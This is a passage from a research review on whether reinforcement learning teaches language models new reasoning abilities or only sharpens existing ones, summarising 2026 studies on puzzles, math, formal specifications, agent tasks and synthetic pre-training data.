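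Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify Boolean circuits. The shortcuts also worked with new variables and on a type of simplification that training never required. The token limit helps explain why the base models failed, so some of this gain is what Shan Yang would call finishing. But the models finished by using steps they had rarely or never produced before.

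In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on puzzles can extend a model's ability in hard math. They started from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model, which avoids the doubts about Qwen, and trained it only on four kinds of logic puzzle. They measured math ability on the 100 problems in the hard section of OlymMATH, with 32 attempts at each.

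| Stage | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 16% |
| After fine-tuning on a stronger model's puzzle solutions | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual correct attempts | 36% |

The last two rows are alternatives that both start from the fine-tuned model. The total gain of 20 points is unlikely to be chance, but each difference of 6 or 7 problems could be. The first 7 points came from imitating a stronger model rather than from reinforcement learning. Both versions with reinforcement learning also did better than the fine-tuned model on puzzle grids larger than those in training.

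Maniparambil and colleagues used a classifier to label each part of the model's reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to longer sequences of calculating and checking on the math problems. However, the model proposed tentative ideas 70% less often and abandoned failed approaches 80% less often than after fine-tuning. The bonus for unusual correct attempts largely restored both behaviors. This suggests that one way sharpening can happen is that the model gets better at carrying out its first idea but becomes less likely to try another.

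### Larger models and different starting points

Results from larger models are also mixed. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write formal specifications of programs, which software can check. Given 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, it solved 85.7% before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and failed on one that the starting model had solved. In *KARL* (2026), GLM 4.5 Air scored higher with two attempts after reinforcement learning on search tasks than it had with 16 attempts before. That is a large improvement, but 16 attempts are too few to rule out sharpening.

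*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in agent tasks. It compared 14 base models, with 3 to 35 billion parameters, with their released versions. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the base version of Gemma-4-31B solved more than 85% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56% for the released version. The base version pulled ahead after about three attempts, whereas the 4-billion-parameter base model had still not caught up with its released version after 128. The released 31-billion-parameter model solved 26% of the tasks on every attempt, up from 0% for the base version, but it never solved 44% of them, up from 12.4%.

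These comparisons include the effects of everything developers did after pre-training, so reinforcement learning may not be the main cause. Oh and colleagues also gave the base models a more forgiving way to call tools and turned off the released models' reasoning mode. However, they found a similar loss when they applied reinforcement learning to a single agent task. Such a loss matters to someone who has an exact checker and can run many attempts, because the checker can pick out a rare correct answer.

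Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the results differ because the models start with different abilities. If a model already produces complete solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning makes them more common. If it can do every step but can't put the steps together, reinforcement learning may teach it to combine them. If it can't do the steps, it needs other training first.

Qu tested this with three small models on synthetic tasks. Even models that performed every step reliably could fail to improve if no attempt during training produced a complete solution. Any pass-or-fail reward has this limit. A modest amount of supervised training on combined steps made reinforcement learning effective. The order of training can matter too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pre-trained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on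 GSM8K. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mainly raised pass@1.

### Adding symbolic problems to earlier training

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do, generated problems may be more useful earlier in training. Sileo and colleagues tested this in the March 2026 version of Reasoning Core. They trained a 56-million-parameter model from scratch on each of two text collections, and fine-tuned an existing 68-million-parameter model on a set of instructions. Each run used 500 million tokens of ordinary text and up to 500 million tokens of generated problems with answers. Half the generated problems included worked steps where these were available.

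Models this small rarely give correct answers, so Sileo and colleagues measured how much probability the models assigned to the right answers on PlatinumBench, a set of 15 tasks in areas such as math, logic and reading tables. Adding generated problems improved the results with all three text collections and slightly improved the prediction of ordinary text. The best mix had half as many generated tokens as ordinary ones.

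That mix also made training 50% longer, and Sileo and colleagues did not compare it with adding the same amount of ordinary text, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. The models had about a hundredth as many parameters as a 7-billion-parameter model, and Sileo and colleagues ran each setup only twice. They did not follow up with reinforcement learning, so it remains unclear whether early practice on symbolic problems would help a model learn more from reinforcement learning.
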